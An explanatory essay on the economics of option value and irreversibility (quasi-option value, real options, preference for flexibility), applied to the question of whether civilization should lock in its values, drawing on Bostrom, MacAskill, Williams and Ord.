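# Option value and irreversibility as reasons to keep human values open to change

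## The question and the economics of irreversible choice

Option value is the economist's term for the value of being able to choose later. A town that leaves its river alone this year can still dam it next year, but it can't undo the decision once it has flooded the valley. If the townspeople will know more next year than they do now, leaving the river alone has value to them beyond the fish and the view. Economists have spent half a century working out how large that extra value is and when it arises.

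The same reasoning applies to the much larger choice of whether a civilization should let its values keep changing, as they have over the centuries, or at some point settle on the best values it has found and keep them. The choice is hardest when a fixed set of values is available and, by the best present estimate, a world run on it would go better than one whose values keep shifting in directions nobody controls. The option-value argument for rejecting the fixed set even then is that the estimate may turn out to be wrong, and only people who have kept the choice open could do anything about it. This is separate from the argument that variety is good for its own sake.

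Values here are the standards by which people and their institutions rank outcomes as better or worse. Open-ended value change is change in those standards that leaves further change possible and that nobody steers toward a fixed end point. Its opposite is value lock-in, which the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Value lock-in* defines as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future of Earth-originating life can no longer change. This definition is slightly too strict. The term should also cover states in which change is possible but very unlikely, since they raise nearly all the same problems. The philosopher William MacAskill uses the term more loosely still. *What is lock-in?* summarizes his meaning as one ideology or value system taking control of a region or the whole world and persisting for an extremely long time.

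MacAskill compares the present to the Hundred Schools of Thought, the centuries in ancient China when rival moral and political philosophies competed and none had yet won. He thinks new technology could end the present period of competition. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a commentary on his book at the blog Crooked Timber, quotes the comparison and adds that the same era is also called the Warring States period. New ideas flourished amid relentless war there, as they did in Machiavelli's Italy. Openness can therefore come with harm, and any argument for it has to weigh that harm.

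A one-time replacement puts a new set of values in charge for good. The obvious candidate is a transfer of control to AI systems whose values are fixed. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill lists institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence among the events that are fairly likely within present lifetimes and would have extremely persistent effects. A replacement is itself a change of values, possibly a very large one, so a general preference for change is no reason to favor open-ended change over it. The relevant difference is whether values can still change afterwards.

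Expected value is an average of the worth of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. A ticket that pays 100 with probability one half, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 50. Expected value now is what present evaluators (the people choosing now) calculate from today's probabilities and standards of worth. Later decision-makers (whoever can choose again if the choice stays open) may have better probabilities. They may also have different standards, which cause most of the difficulty.

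### How expected net benefit misjudges a wilderness

Governments considering a dam or a mine usually ask for a cost-benefit analysis. Analysts estimate the costs and benefits for each year, reduce the later ones by a discount rate, and sum them. The sum is the net present value, or NPV, and the textbook advice is to build if it is positive. Since nobody knows the future figures, analysts use averages.

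Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began from the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated a matter of probabilities as if it were certain. They considered a tract of wild land whose development is irreversible. The future benefits of keeping it wild are unknown, but people will learn more about them over time. An analyst who replaces the unknown benefits with their average in effect decides today what to do with the land later, even though that decision could wait until more is known. Arrow and Fisher showed that preservation has an extra value once the analyst allows for this, which they called quasi-option value. The French economist Claude Henry published the same basic point that year, calling it the "irreversibility effect". Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in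 Environmental Economics*, conceded that using averages in this way may look irrational, but said that generations of analysts, including himself, had done it.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe quasi-option value as a notional tax on development. A planner who ignores the prospect of learning will be too quick to develop, and a tax of the right size corrects this. Arrow and Fisher had written that irreversibility reduces the benefits of a project, which one then weighs against the costs in the usual way. Development should still go ahead now if the immediate gains are large enough.

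Quasi-option value is the gain from being able to use later information if the land is still wild. In 1984 the economist A. Myrick Freeman disputed that it had to be positive. Fisher and Hanemann traced the disagreement to a confusion between quasi-option value and the net benefit of preserving over developing. Quasi-option value can never be negative, because nobody has to act on information, but the net benefit can be. Showing that keeping a choice open has positive option value therefore does very little to establish whether to keep it open. Fisher and Hanemann did agree with Freeman that quasi-option value comes out of doing the decision analysis properly and is not a separate good that an analyst could measure, like timber or tourism.

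*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) uses the example of a wild relative of corn that botanists found during a deliberate search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant grows back each year and resists several major virus diseases. If someone had cleared the site first, farmers could never have used it. Fisher and Hanemann imagine the decision before anyone knew about the plant, with a probability of 0.25 that preserving the habitat yields any benefit at all. The expected future benefit is $3.111 billion for development and only $0.763 billion for preservation. Yet the option value is $0.328 billion, and development should not go ahead unless its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by at least that much. Fisher and Hanemann acknowledge that the plant had already been found when they wrote, but the reasoning still holds. An alternative that looks much worse on average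 can be worth keeping open because it turns out much better in a minority of cases.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that quasi-option value is related to the value of information in general but distinct from it. Quasi-option value is the value of information conditional on not yet having taken the irreversible step. For example, learning about rare plants in the valley is worth nothing to a planner who has already flooded it or will flood it regardless.

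### The same thought in investment

Economists who study firms reached a related result in a different way. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) gave it its standard form, but the simplest example comes from Pindyck's earlier *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990). In that example, a firm can build a factory for $800 that makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. With interest at 10 percent, the stream of widgets is worth $1,100 on average, so building now has a net present value (NPV) of $300, and the textbook rule favors building.

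But the firm could wait a year and build only if the price has gone up. Half the time it would then spend $800 on a factory worth $1,650, and half the time it would spend nothing. Discounted to today, that plan is worth $386, which is $86 more than building now. That $86 is the value of the flexibility, and the firm should wait even though the project is profitable on average.

Pindyck compares the firm to the holder of a call option, a contract that gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at an agreed price. The term "real option" comes from this comparison and means a similar right to make an irreversible investment at a time of one's choosing. Investing "kills" the option, so the firm should count the option's value as part of the cost. In the example, the full cost of building now is $800 plus the option's value of $386, which is more than the $1,100 the factory is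 worth.

A firm that waits also loses a year of sales. In Pindyck's example, the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, because the lost revenue would then outweigh the protection against a fall in price. And if a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one producer, the firm may have little or no option to wait.

### An older meaning of the term

The term "option value" already had another meaning, which causes some confusion. *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods* (Weisbrod, 1964) considers people who might one day want to visit a park. *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) retells the example of a private owner who runs a park of giant sequoias and charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay. If the revenue still doesn't cover the costs, the owner closes the park. Yet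 many people who have never visited would have paid something to keep the option of visiting, and the owner has no way to charge them for it. Weisbrod thought this demand was significant for goods that people buy rarely and unpredictably, and that are very costly to bring back once production has stopped.

Other economists then argued about whether this was a new value. Cotton Lindsay likened it to an insurance premium, a payment for relief from worry about future supply. Millard Long thought it was ordinary consumer's surplus (the gap between what people would pay and what they do pay) under another name. Economists eventually came to treat it as a matter of attitudes to risk. Graham-Tomasi (1993) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Weisbrod's value derives from risk aversion, while Arrow and Fisher derived theirs for a risk-neutral decision-maker who expects to learn. Fisher adds that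 Weisbrod's value can be negative as well as positive.

This distinction matters for the argument about human values. Some people would refuse to fix a civilization's values because they dislike gambling with stakes of that size. That may be a good reason, but someone more willing to take risks can reject it. Quasi-option value applies even to people who care only about expected value, because they will miscalculate that value if they leave out their own ability to learn.

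### Three ways to value not acting

The relation between quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck value was unclear for some years. Fisher argued in 1997 that they were formally the same. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out the flaws in his proof. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into a part that matches quasi-option value exactly and a part that comes from postponement itself, even without uncertainty. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, then brought these values together in one small model, which is the most convenient to use.

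In each of two periods, now and later, a decision-maker either leaves an ecosystem alone or alters it. The choice now, x₁, is 0 for leaving it alone and 1 for altering it, and the later choice, x₂, uses the same values. Irreversibility means that if x₁ = 1, then x₂ must also be 1. Welfare is u₁(x₁) now plus u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) later, where θ is whatever the decision-maker does not yet know, such as what the ecosystem will prove to be worth. The decision-maker learns θ by the start of the later period.

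No choices remain after the ecosystem is altered, so the value of altering it now is u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)], where E is the average over the possible values of θ. The value of leaving it alone depends on how far ahead the decision-maker thinks, and Traeger distinguishes three cases.

| Symbol | Value of leaving the ecosystem alone now | What the decision-maker allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Vⁿ(0) | u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)] | It is now or never: an ecosystem left alone today stays so |
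| Vᵖ(0) | u₁(0) + max over x₂ of E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)] | The project can go ahead later, but with no new information |
| Vˡ(0) | u₁(0) + E[max over x₂ of u₂(0, x₂, θ)] | The project can go ahead later, and θ will be known by then |

Vᵖ(0) and Vˡ(0) differ only in the order of two operations, averaging and choosing. For Vᵖ(0), the decision-maker averages over the possible values of θ and then picks the course that does best on average. For Vˡ(0), the decision-maker picks the best course for each possible value of θ and then averages the results. Choosing case by case can never do worse than choosing once for all cases, because the decision-maker can always make the same choice in every case. This follows from Jensen's inequality, on which Fisher and Hanemann base their proof.

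The definitions are then simple subtractions:

- NPV = Vⁿ(1) − Vⁿ(0), the ordinary comparison of acting now with never acting.
- SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0), the simple option value: what it is worth to be able to carry out the project later, with no learning.
- QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), the quasi-option value: what learning adds, given that one has waited.

Altering the ecosystem now has the same value on all three ways of thinking, so Vˡ(1) = Vⁿ(1), and a line of algebra gives the advantage of waiting:

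Vˡ(0) − Vˡ(1) = QOV + SOV − NPV

Hence the rule: act now only if NPV exceeds QOV + SOV. A positive NPV is no longer enough.

The Dixit-Pindyck value is the highest value attainable when the decision can be postponed, minus the highest value attainable when the choice is now or never, or max{Vˡ(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{Vⁿ(1), Vⁿ(0)}. Unlike QOV, it is a net value. When acting at once is still the best choice, QOV may be positive, but the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero because the option to postpone would go unused. The Dixit-Pindyck value is more convenient if the only question is when to act. Traeger recommends QOV and SOV for understanding the trade-offs involved, which an argument about values needs to do.

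### A valley

Suppose a government can either develop a valley or preserve it. Development yields 2 now and 5 later. Preservation yields nothing now. The government will later learn whether the valley in its natural state is worth 12, which has a probability of 0.4, or nothing. If it is worth nothing, the government can still develop it and collect the 5.

| Plan | Now | Later, if nature is worth 12 (probability 0.4) | Later, if nature is worth 0 (probability 0.6) | Expected total |
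|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7.0 |
| Preserve for good | 0 | 12 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Wait, then choose without new information | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Wait, then choose knowing the worth | 0 | 12 | 5 | 7.8 |

The NPV of developing now is 7.0 − 4.8 = 2.2, so an analyst who considered only NPV would develop now. The simple option value is 5.0 − 4.8 = 0.2, because a government that could postpone but learned nothing would still develop later, and would do slightly better than by preserving for good. The quasi-option value is 7.8 − 5.0 = 2.8. The two option values add up to 3.0, which exceeds the NPV by 0.8, so waiting is better. The Dixit-Pindyck value is also 0.8, because the best plan is worth 7.8 when the timing is open and 7.0 when the choice is now or never.

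By waiting, the government gives up the first-period gain of 2, but what it learns is worth 2.8, so it should wait. If the first-period gain had been 3, building at once would have been the better choice.

The example also clears up an ambiguity in the original question. The fixed choice "looks better today" if developing now, worth 7.0, is compared with preserving for good, worth 4.8. That comparison makes waiting seem to sacrifice expected value for an open future, but it leaves out the option of waiting and then choosing well, which is worth more than developing now by the government's own figures. Waiting gives up only the 2 that development would have earned in the first period. It can still look unwise afterwards, because in six cases out of ten the valley proves worthless in its natural state and the government ends up with 5 when it could have had 7.

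The result depends on the probability that the valley is worth 12. If the other numbers stay the same and this probability is above about 0.58, even the plain NPV comparison favors preservation, without counting option value. Below about 0.29, development should start at once, whether or not waiting would bring new information. Option value changes the decision only between these two probabilities. That range is broad, but an advocate of keeping things open has to show that the case at hand falls inside it.

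Whether to wait also depends on patience. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, and postponing it multiplies the whole net payoff by a discount factor β. The NPV is 1, the SOV is β and the QOV is half of β. Waiting is better only if the SOV and QOV together exceed the NPV, which requires β to be above two thirds. A decision-maker with a lower β should invest immediately.

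Evidence on the size of these values is thin and mixed. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's handbook on environmental cost-benefit analysis, cites a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Erwin Bulte and colleagues. They found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right, such as the value of the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. A survey of only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake, in Iowa, suggests that the value of waiting can be large. Respondents wanted a large discount to commit to the clean-up immediately when they could have spent another year learning what it was worth to them. This "commitment cost" was more than 75 percent of the total they would pay. Neither study indicates a general size for these values, and there is no reason to expect one.

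### What the result needs

The argument goes through only under certain conditions, and the valley shows how much weight each one bears.

Quasi-option value requires uncertainty. If the government already knew what the valley was worth, Vˡ(0) and Vᵖ(0) would be equal and the quasi-option value would be zero. Of the conditions, this is the least likely to fail for human values, though some people feel certain about theirs.

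Option value depends on irreversibility, which comes in degrees. Suppose the government could develop the valley now and restore it later at a price. If restoration costs less than 5, the government should develop at once, take the 2, and pay for restoration only if nature turns out to be worth 12. If restoration costs more than 5, waiting is better. The OECD gives the example of farmland that grows back into secondary forest, which looks much like the original forest but has a different ecology. Graham-Tomasi's definition of flexibility suits such partly reversible cases. One position is more flexible than another if, for any given cost, a wider set of later positions can be reached from it. By that definition, a constitution that needs a two-thirds majority to amend is less flexible than an ordinary statute, but far more flexible than a regime that no one can remove. Both sides of a choice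 can also be irreversible. In climate policy, for example, neither the money spent nor a melted ice sheet can be recovered. In such cases, irreversibility may favor acting sooner.

Waiting for information is useful only if it arrives while there is still something to decide. Ignorance that nothing can resolve gives no reason for delay, according to the OECD chapter. In the valley example, the government's chance of learning the truth before the later choice must be above about 71 percent for waiting to be worthwhile.

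The source of the information also matters. Arrow and Fisher assumed that it comes whether or not anyone develops the land, as when botanists study a wild plant. Fisher and Hanemann contrasted this with oil off the coast of California, where people have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether the field is worth exploiting. If people can learn only by developing, the case for some development now is stronger. Fisher and Hanemann thought cases like the wild plant were more common in environmental policy, where the uncertainty is mostly about what nature is worth. It is less clear which kind of case is more common with human values. People can study a moral outlook from outside, but they may be able to learn some of what it is like to live by it only by doing so. A small trial that leaves the rest of the world free to decline the outlook would be the equivalent of an exploratory well.

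The last condition is that whoever makes the later choice must use the information for the same ends as the person who waited. The economists hardly needed to mention it. It is implicit in Traeger's notation, where the later decision-maker maximizes the same function, u₂, that the earlier one averages over. This assumption is harmless for a firm that wants profit this year and next, and a tolerable simplification for a planning ministry.

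This condition is the hard one to meet when the choice is about values. In the valley example, people may come to revere wild places during the waiting period, so that they would keep the valley even if it proved worthless by the standards of those who waited. By those earlier standards, a wait that ends this way is worth 4.8 instead of 7.8. If the chance of such a conversion is above about 27 percent, the present evaluators do better, by their own standards, to develop at once, even though the facts about the valley have not changed. Merely unpredictable tastes would be easier to handle, provided the present evaluators counted satisfying those tastes as a gain, whatever they turned out to be.

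The present evaluators might also think that the people who came to revere the valley had noticed something that was already there. Then the change in values belongs with θ, among the things the present evaluators were waiting to find out, and the 4.8 is a miscalculation, because it uses standards they would have given up if they had seen what their successors saw. The arithmetic differs between the two readings only once someone chooses which set of standards to use in u₂, which is an input to the model.

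## The case from moral learning

If the people who come to revere the valley are right about it, their change of values is moral learning, meaning that the present evaluators would accept it as a correction once they knew what had led to it. Several philosophers think that much future value change could be of this kind, and that present values need correcting so badly that ruling out correction would be a serious mistake.

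*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an extract from a master's thesis, quotes and then criticizes an argument the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2013. Bostrom argued that because people are deeply uncertain about their ultimate aims, "our ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly" has high option value, and people should protect it and if possible strengthen it. He thought the best way to make a valuable future more likely is plausibly to ensure that future humanity has great powers and is inclined to use them wisely. People must therefore prevent any existential catastrophe, which he defines as either the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or its permanent and drastic failure to achieve its potential. A world stuck forever with bad values could be such a failure even if nobody died.

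Bostrom wants to preserve two abilities, recognizing value and steering by it, which is not quite the same as defending open-ended value change. A civilization whose values shift with every fashion or conquest may have neither ability. But fixing its values permanently would certainly end the steering, so his argument counts against value lock-in even where it offers little support for the way values change now.

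### Why some present values are probably wrong

Bostrom starts from uncertainty about aims. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, makes the stronger claim that liberal Western societies are probably doing something terrible without knowing it. He uses "moral catastrophe" to mean wrongdoing that is serious (closer to death or slavery than to insult), large in scale, and the responsibility of many members of a society.

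Williams's first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society had horrific moral blind spots, and many of the people who did the worst things were sincere. The Romans were proud of abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. They had made real progress but couldn't see how much more was needed, and people today are in the same position. Williams admits that he is no historian, and that some generation may eventually get everything right. But the parents of that generation will probably have got nearly everything right, and his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted, so his generation is probably not the one.

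Brilliant moral philosophers have been no less prone to moral error. In the interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), MacAskill points out that Immanuel Kant thought women had no place in civil society and ranked the races by moral worth.

Williams's other argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that each of 15 practices, such as legal abortion or the American rate of imprisonment, is not catastrophically wrong. If these judgments are independent, the chance that all 15 are correct is 0.95^15, or about 46 percent. A person can therefore be confident about each practice and still think it more likely than not that at least one is a catastrophe.

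The independence assumption matters. If errors came together, so that a society wrong about prisons was also wrong about everything else on the list, the chance of having avoided them all could be as high as 95 percent. If no two errors could occur together, it would be 25 percent. Williams leans toward the lower end because many of the candidates are opposites. A country can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently, for example. He also thinks a full list would be far longer than 15. I would not put much weight on any particular figure, but even the most favorable one leaves a 1 in 20 chance of a wrong comparable to the worst in history.

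The same argument applies to values that nobody has lived by yet. Williams holds that even if society ran exactly as his readers think best, a catastrophe would probably still be taking place. Likewise, a fixed set of values that looks best to present evaluators would probably still allow a catastrophe.

Williams thinks that hedging, as people do who give up meat in case animals matter more than they seem to, protects against only some moral errors. A country may be fighting too many foreign wars or too few, so no number is a safe choice. Money spent guarding against one possible error can't be spent guarding against another, and nobody can hedge against an error that nobody has thought of. But correcting any error requires people to recognize it and then be able to change course, and a society can prepare for both without knowing what it will find. Williams therefore wants a society to have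 nearly the same two abilities as Bostrom does.

### What moral information is worth

MacAskill quantified the idea in his 2014 doctoral thesis. The standard way to value a piece of information in decision analysis is to work out how likely it is to change a decision and how much better the new decision would be. As far as MacAskill knew, analysts had used this method only for facts about how the world will turn out, and had held the ranking of outcomes fixed. He used it to value moral information, which can change that ranking. He defined moral information as anything that should change a person's confidence in a moral claim, whether an argument, an experience or an intuition.

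In one of his examples, a foundation can spend $2.25 billion either on saving 1.5 million people from malaria or on keeping a billion chickens out of factory farms. Its director is 99 percent sure that helping chickens has no value, but sees a 1 percent chance that sparing one chicken is worth a tenth of a human life. On average, the chickens are then worth 1 million lives, so the director should fund the malaria program. But if the director could learn the truth first, there would be a 1 percent chance of finding that the chickens are worth 100 million lives, 98.5 million more than the malaria program would save. The information is therefore worth 985,000 lives on average, and the director should be willing to spend more than a third of the budget on it.

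MacAskill made up the probabilities, and no amount of money could give us certainty about moral questions concerning chickens. He replies that imperfect information complicates the mathematics and is worth less, but that the reasoning still holds.

He then applied the method to human extinction. Someone who thinks that preventing suffering matters much more than promoting happiness might think extinction would be a good thing. MacAskill supposes a probability of 0.8 that adding a person to the world is bad and 0.2 that it is equally good. If humanity lasts another two million years, with ten billion people per century, about 2 × 10¹⁴ people are still to come. He also supposes that 300 years of research would settle whether their existence is good or bad. Counting each life as plus or minus 1, the choices can be set out like those for the valley:

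| Plan | If new lives are bad (probability 0.8) | If new lives are good (probability 0.2) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Survival for good | −2 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | −1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Wait 300 years, then choose without new information | −3 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | −1.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Wait 300 years, then choose knowing the answer | −3 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | about 4 × 10¹³ |

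Waiting for the answer is far better than extinction now, which is far better than permanent survival. The expected loss from the delay is 2.4 × 10¹⁰, and the expected gain is more than 1,600 times as large. The government in the valley example needed a better than 71 percent chance of learning the truth in time. Here a chance of about 1 in 2,200 is enough, because only a tiny share of the people whose existence is at stake would live during the 300 years.

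This result depends almost entirely on the length of the future, because a delay loses little if it is short compared with what follows. If values kept changing for the whole two million years, something might be lost in every century, and the gains would no longer outweigh the losses by so much. MacAskill's arithmetic is therefore a much better argument for postponing a permanent choice than for never making one.

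Some people will object that there are no moral truths to discover. MacAskill answers that he needs very little moral realism, only that people can have better or worse evidence for a moral claim. If morality comes down to what a person would want to want if fully rational, people can still be wrong about what that is, and may find it easier to discover than facts that don't depend on their desires. Williams instead assumes that there are moral facts and addresses his paper to readers who agree.

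### The long reflection

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed that humanity use the time it would gain by waiting to work out its values before it takes any irreversible step. They call this the long reflection, a stable period safe from catastrophe. In Ord's three-part strategy, which *What is existential security* quotes from his book, humanity would first bring existential risk down to a low level and keep it there, then reflect, and only then set about achieving its potential.

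In his 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. They would have much better technology and scientific knowledge than people have now, but would hold off on settling the stars or building civilization in any one way. He said that 10,000 years is nothing if humanity or its descendants last for billions of years. It is a thousandth of one percent of even one billion years. He also thought that people with very different values could agree to aim for the long reflection, since each could hope to be proved right.

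The long reflection is worthwhile only if it improves values rather than merely changing them. Ord writes in *The precipice* that truth is only one of the things that help an idea spread, but that it counts for more where people encourage rigorous debate. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether a thousand years of reflection might be dangerous, because if moral progress is a random walk and the present has been lucky, further change will probably make values worse. MacAskill replied that moral progress generally isn't a random walk, because good arguments have some influence on what people believe, though he called this "a weak force, unfortunately". The long reflection is meant to give that force time to work before anyone locks in a set of values. Philosophers disagree about whether it would lead thoughtful people to the same conclusions.

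The long reflection resembles the year that Pindyck's firm waits to make a better decision about the factory. The reflection ends in a choice, possibly a permanent one. Anyone who wants values to stay revisable indefinitely must also assume that there will always be enough left to learn to justify keeping them open. Neither Ord nor MacAskill needs that assumption.

### Viatopia

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) introduces MacAskill's term for a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. The long reflection is only one proposal for what this intermediate stage could look like. MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open.

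He rejects aiming at a specific utopia for much the same reason that Williams distrusts present morality. Since Plato's *Republic*, people have described perfect societies that look dystopian to later readers, and he expects the same of any designed today. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he said that even as a moral philosopher he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. But he also rejects Karl Popper's recommendation to simply fix the most urgent problems one at a time, because AI far more capable than humans would bring many huge problems at once, and people would need some idea of where they were going to decide which to tackle first.

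A viatopia would have what MacAskill calls societal primary goods, which help a society whatever its aims, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. The term adapts John Rawls's idea of goods that rational people want whatever else they want. A viatopia would also need to be able to choose its direction, so many kinds of future should remain possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments should tend to win. The arrangements that secure all this should be hard to overturn. MacAskill describes the list as provisional.

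The requirement of stability is in tension with the rest. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, Wiblin (2026) reports that MacAskill compares his approach to the US Constitutional Convention, which locked in a process of deliberation and left room for experiment. But a process can favor some conclusions over others, and fixing a process removes some later choices. It is unclear how much a society would have to fix to keep everything else open.

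Williams, by contrast, would make most things easy to change. He suggests sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless people who have lived with it choose to keep it. He criticizes the US constitutional amendment that established Prohibition because it left a later and better-informed majority unable to repeal the policy by ordinary legislation. To stay materially flexible, he thinks a society should also save for moral emergencies as it does for military ones, and stop building towns that people can only get around by car, in case it one day has good reason to abolish private cars. Such flexibility would help a society correct its errors, but would also increase the risk of losing good policies.

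### The argument in five premises

Bostrom, MacAskill and Williams don't argue in the same way, but their reasoning fits a common form:

1. The present evaluators are probably wrong about some values that matter a great deal, and they don't know which ones. This is the model's condition of uncertainty, with the worth of different values as part of the unknown θ.
2. Fixing a set of values now would make its errors permanent, or nearly so. This is irreversibility.
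3. If the choice stays open, people will discover some of these errors while they can still correct them. This is the condition that information arrives in time, and that people can get it without taking the irreversible step.
4. Later decision-makers will be able and willing to act on what they learn, and the present evaluators would accept the result as a correction. This is the condition that the later choice serves the same ends, so that u₂ still measures what the people who waited cared about.
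5. The expected gain from correcting errors is greater than the expected cost of keeping the choice open. This is the decision rule itself: QOV and SOV together exceed NPV.

It follows that people should not fix any set of values for good now, even the set that looks best to them.

The premise about error has the strongest support, since a little history is enough to make it plausible. Extinction is certain to be irreversible, but it is less certain that changes in values would be. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues only that this century might see a lock-in of values and institutions that shapes civilization indefinitely. The claim that people will learn rests largely on past moral progress, which people judge by standards that came from the same history. The claim about later decision-makers has the weakest support. Bostrom hopes for successors inclined to use their powers wisely,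 but humanity's survival doesn't guarantee such successors, and critics argue that bad futures are precisely the ones where nobody would use the option.

Only the fifth premise supports the claim that a worse expected outcome now is acceptable. The other four show at most that the option has some value, which may be less than the value of what is given up to keep it. As with the valley, though, the sacrifice is only a near-term loss and a real chance that waiting will turn out to be pointless.

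### What each of them would give up

In the passage, Bostrom calls the option value great but does not quantify it, whereas MacAskill does in his thesis. On his assumptions, humanity should accept 300 more years and 30 billion more lives, even though it is 80 percent likely that each of those lives makes the world worse. He would give up 10,000 years of expansion into space for the long reflection.

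His concrete proposals for the present are more limited. In a 2026 interview published by 80,000 Hours, he favors slowing or even pausing AI development once AI systems are at about human level and are doing AI research themselves. He opposes an immediate halt to new training runs because it would let less careful developers catch up with the leaders. He also wants power to remain widely distributed, though he grants that it is "not an insane view" that a single powerful actor could guide the world through a dangerous period more safely. He objects that any single actor probably has the wrong moral views, and that people with total power rarely meet the disagreement that might improve their views. If a single actor would in fact be safer, he is accepting some extra risk of catastrophe to keep moral learning going.

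Williams would accept the largest sacrifices in everyday life. Since people rightly fought wars to end slavery and stop the Holocaust, he thinks that finding and ending an unrecognized catastrophe of similar size also justifies sacrifice on the scale of a war. He would consider several measures if there were reason to think they would speed up moral and scientific progress: more austere lifestyles, less privacy, medical care that puts keeping people productive ahead of easing the suffering of the old and dying, and schools that concentrate on the most talented children. He concedes that these measures might turn out to be among the wrongs that need reversing.

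Williams's hardest case is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 but the states never ratified. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment granting that power, and it might have prevented the Civil War. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have rejected it, because they might have been wrong, and a disastrous war was better than locking the country into a policy that might prove abhorrent. Readers today accept this easily because they know slavery was wrong. A supporter of slavery in 1861 would have had to weigh a likely war against an error he thought improbable, and Williams doesn't say how improbable the error would have to be for peace to be worth the risk.

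## The case from uncertain future preferences

Even someone who thinks ethical views can't be right or wrong, and so sees no mistakes to correct, can have a reason to keep values open. People who live later may want different things, as most people at 60 want different things from what they wanted at 20, and those who choose now may wish to leave them able to get those things. This reason applies even if the later preferences are no more correct than the current ones.

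Looking after one's own later self is ordinary prudence, though it is hard to say how to choose for a self whose values will have changed. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has written a book on this problem. Looking after people who don't exist yet requires some concern for others, but no belief in moral truths that they might discover. In both cases, the unknown θ in the valley model now includes what people will want, and u₂ measures how much of it they get.

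### Choosing a menu before knowing one's appetite

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave this idea its standard mathematical form. In his model, a person first picks a menu, which is a set of alternatives, and later picks one item from it. Kreps studied people who consider a menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it, and who sometimes consider two menus combined strictly better than either one alone.

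That second preference would make no sense if she knew her future tastes. If she were sure she would want meat, she would value a menu of meat and fish the same as a menu of only meat, because she would order the meat anyway. The same goes for fish. So if she would pay extra to add the missing dish to either single-dish menu, a natural explanation is that she doesn't know which she will want.

Kreps proved that anyone whose choices among menus meet a few weak conditions behaves as if she valued a menu x by this formula:

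V(x) = Σ over s of [max over b in x of U(b, s)]

Here b is an item on the menu, s is a "subjective state", meaning a possible later ranking of the items, and U(b, s) is how much she would like item b in that state. She finds the item she would like best in each state and adds up their values. Suppose she likes meat at 10 and fish at 4 in one state, and the reverse in the other. Meat alone and fish alone are then each worth 14, and the menu with both is worth 20. The larger menu is worth more because she chooses separately in each state instead of once for all of them, which is also why Vˡ(0) could exceed Vᵖ(0) for the valley.

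The states are subjective because Kreps inferred them from a person's choices instead of listing them in advance. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, take up his later suggestion that the model also covers people who can't foresee what will happen. Such a person may know that her picture of the future is incomplete and still act as if she had a coherent list of the ways she might come to feel about her options. This helps when the subject is values, since nobody can list the events that will change people's minds over the next 500 years.

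However, different expectations about future tastes can lead to the same choices. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a person who chooses between menus drawn from the same three dishes and always prefers a longer menu. She may think that any of the three could become her favorite and that she will be indifferent between the other two. Or she may have three strict rankings in mind, each with a different dish on top. Both explanations fit all her choices. Dekel and colleagues can tell them apart only by adding lotteries to the menu, such as an even chance of the first dish or the second. She might sometimes want such a lottery if she expects strict rankings, but never if she expects to be indifferent between the two dishes that aren't her favorite.

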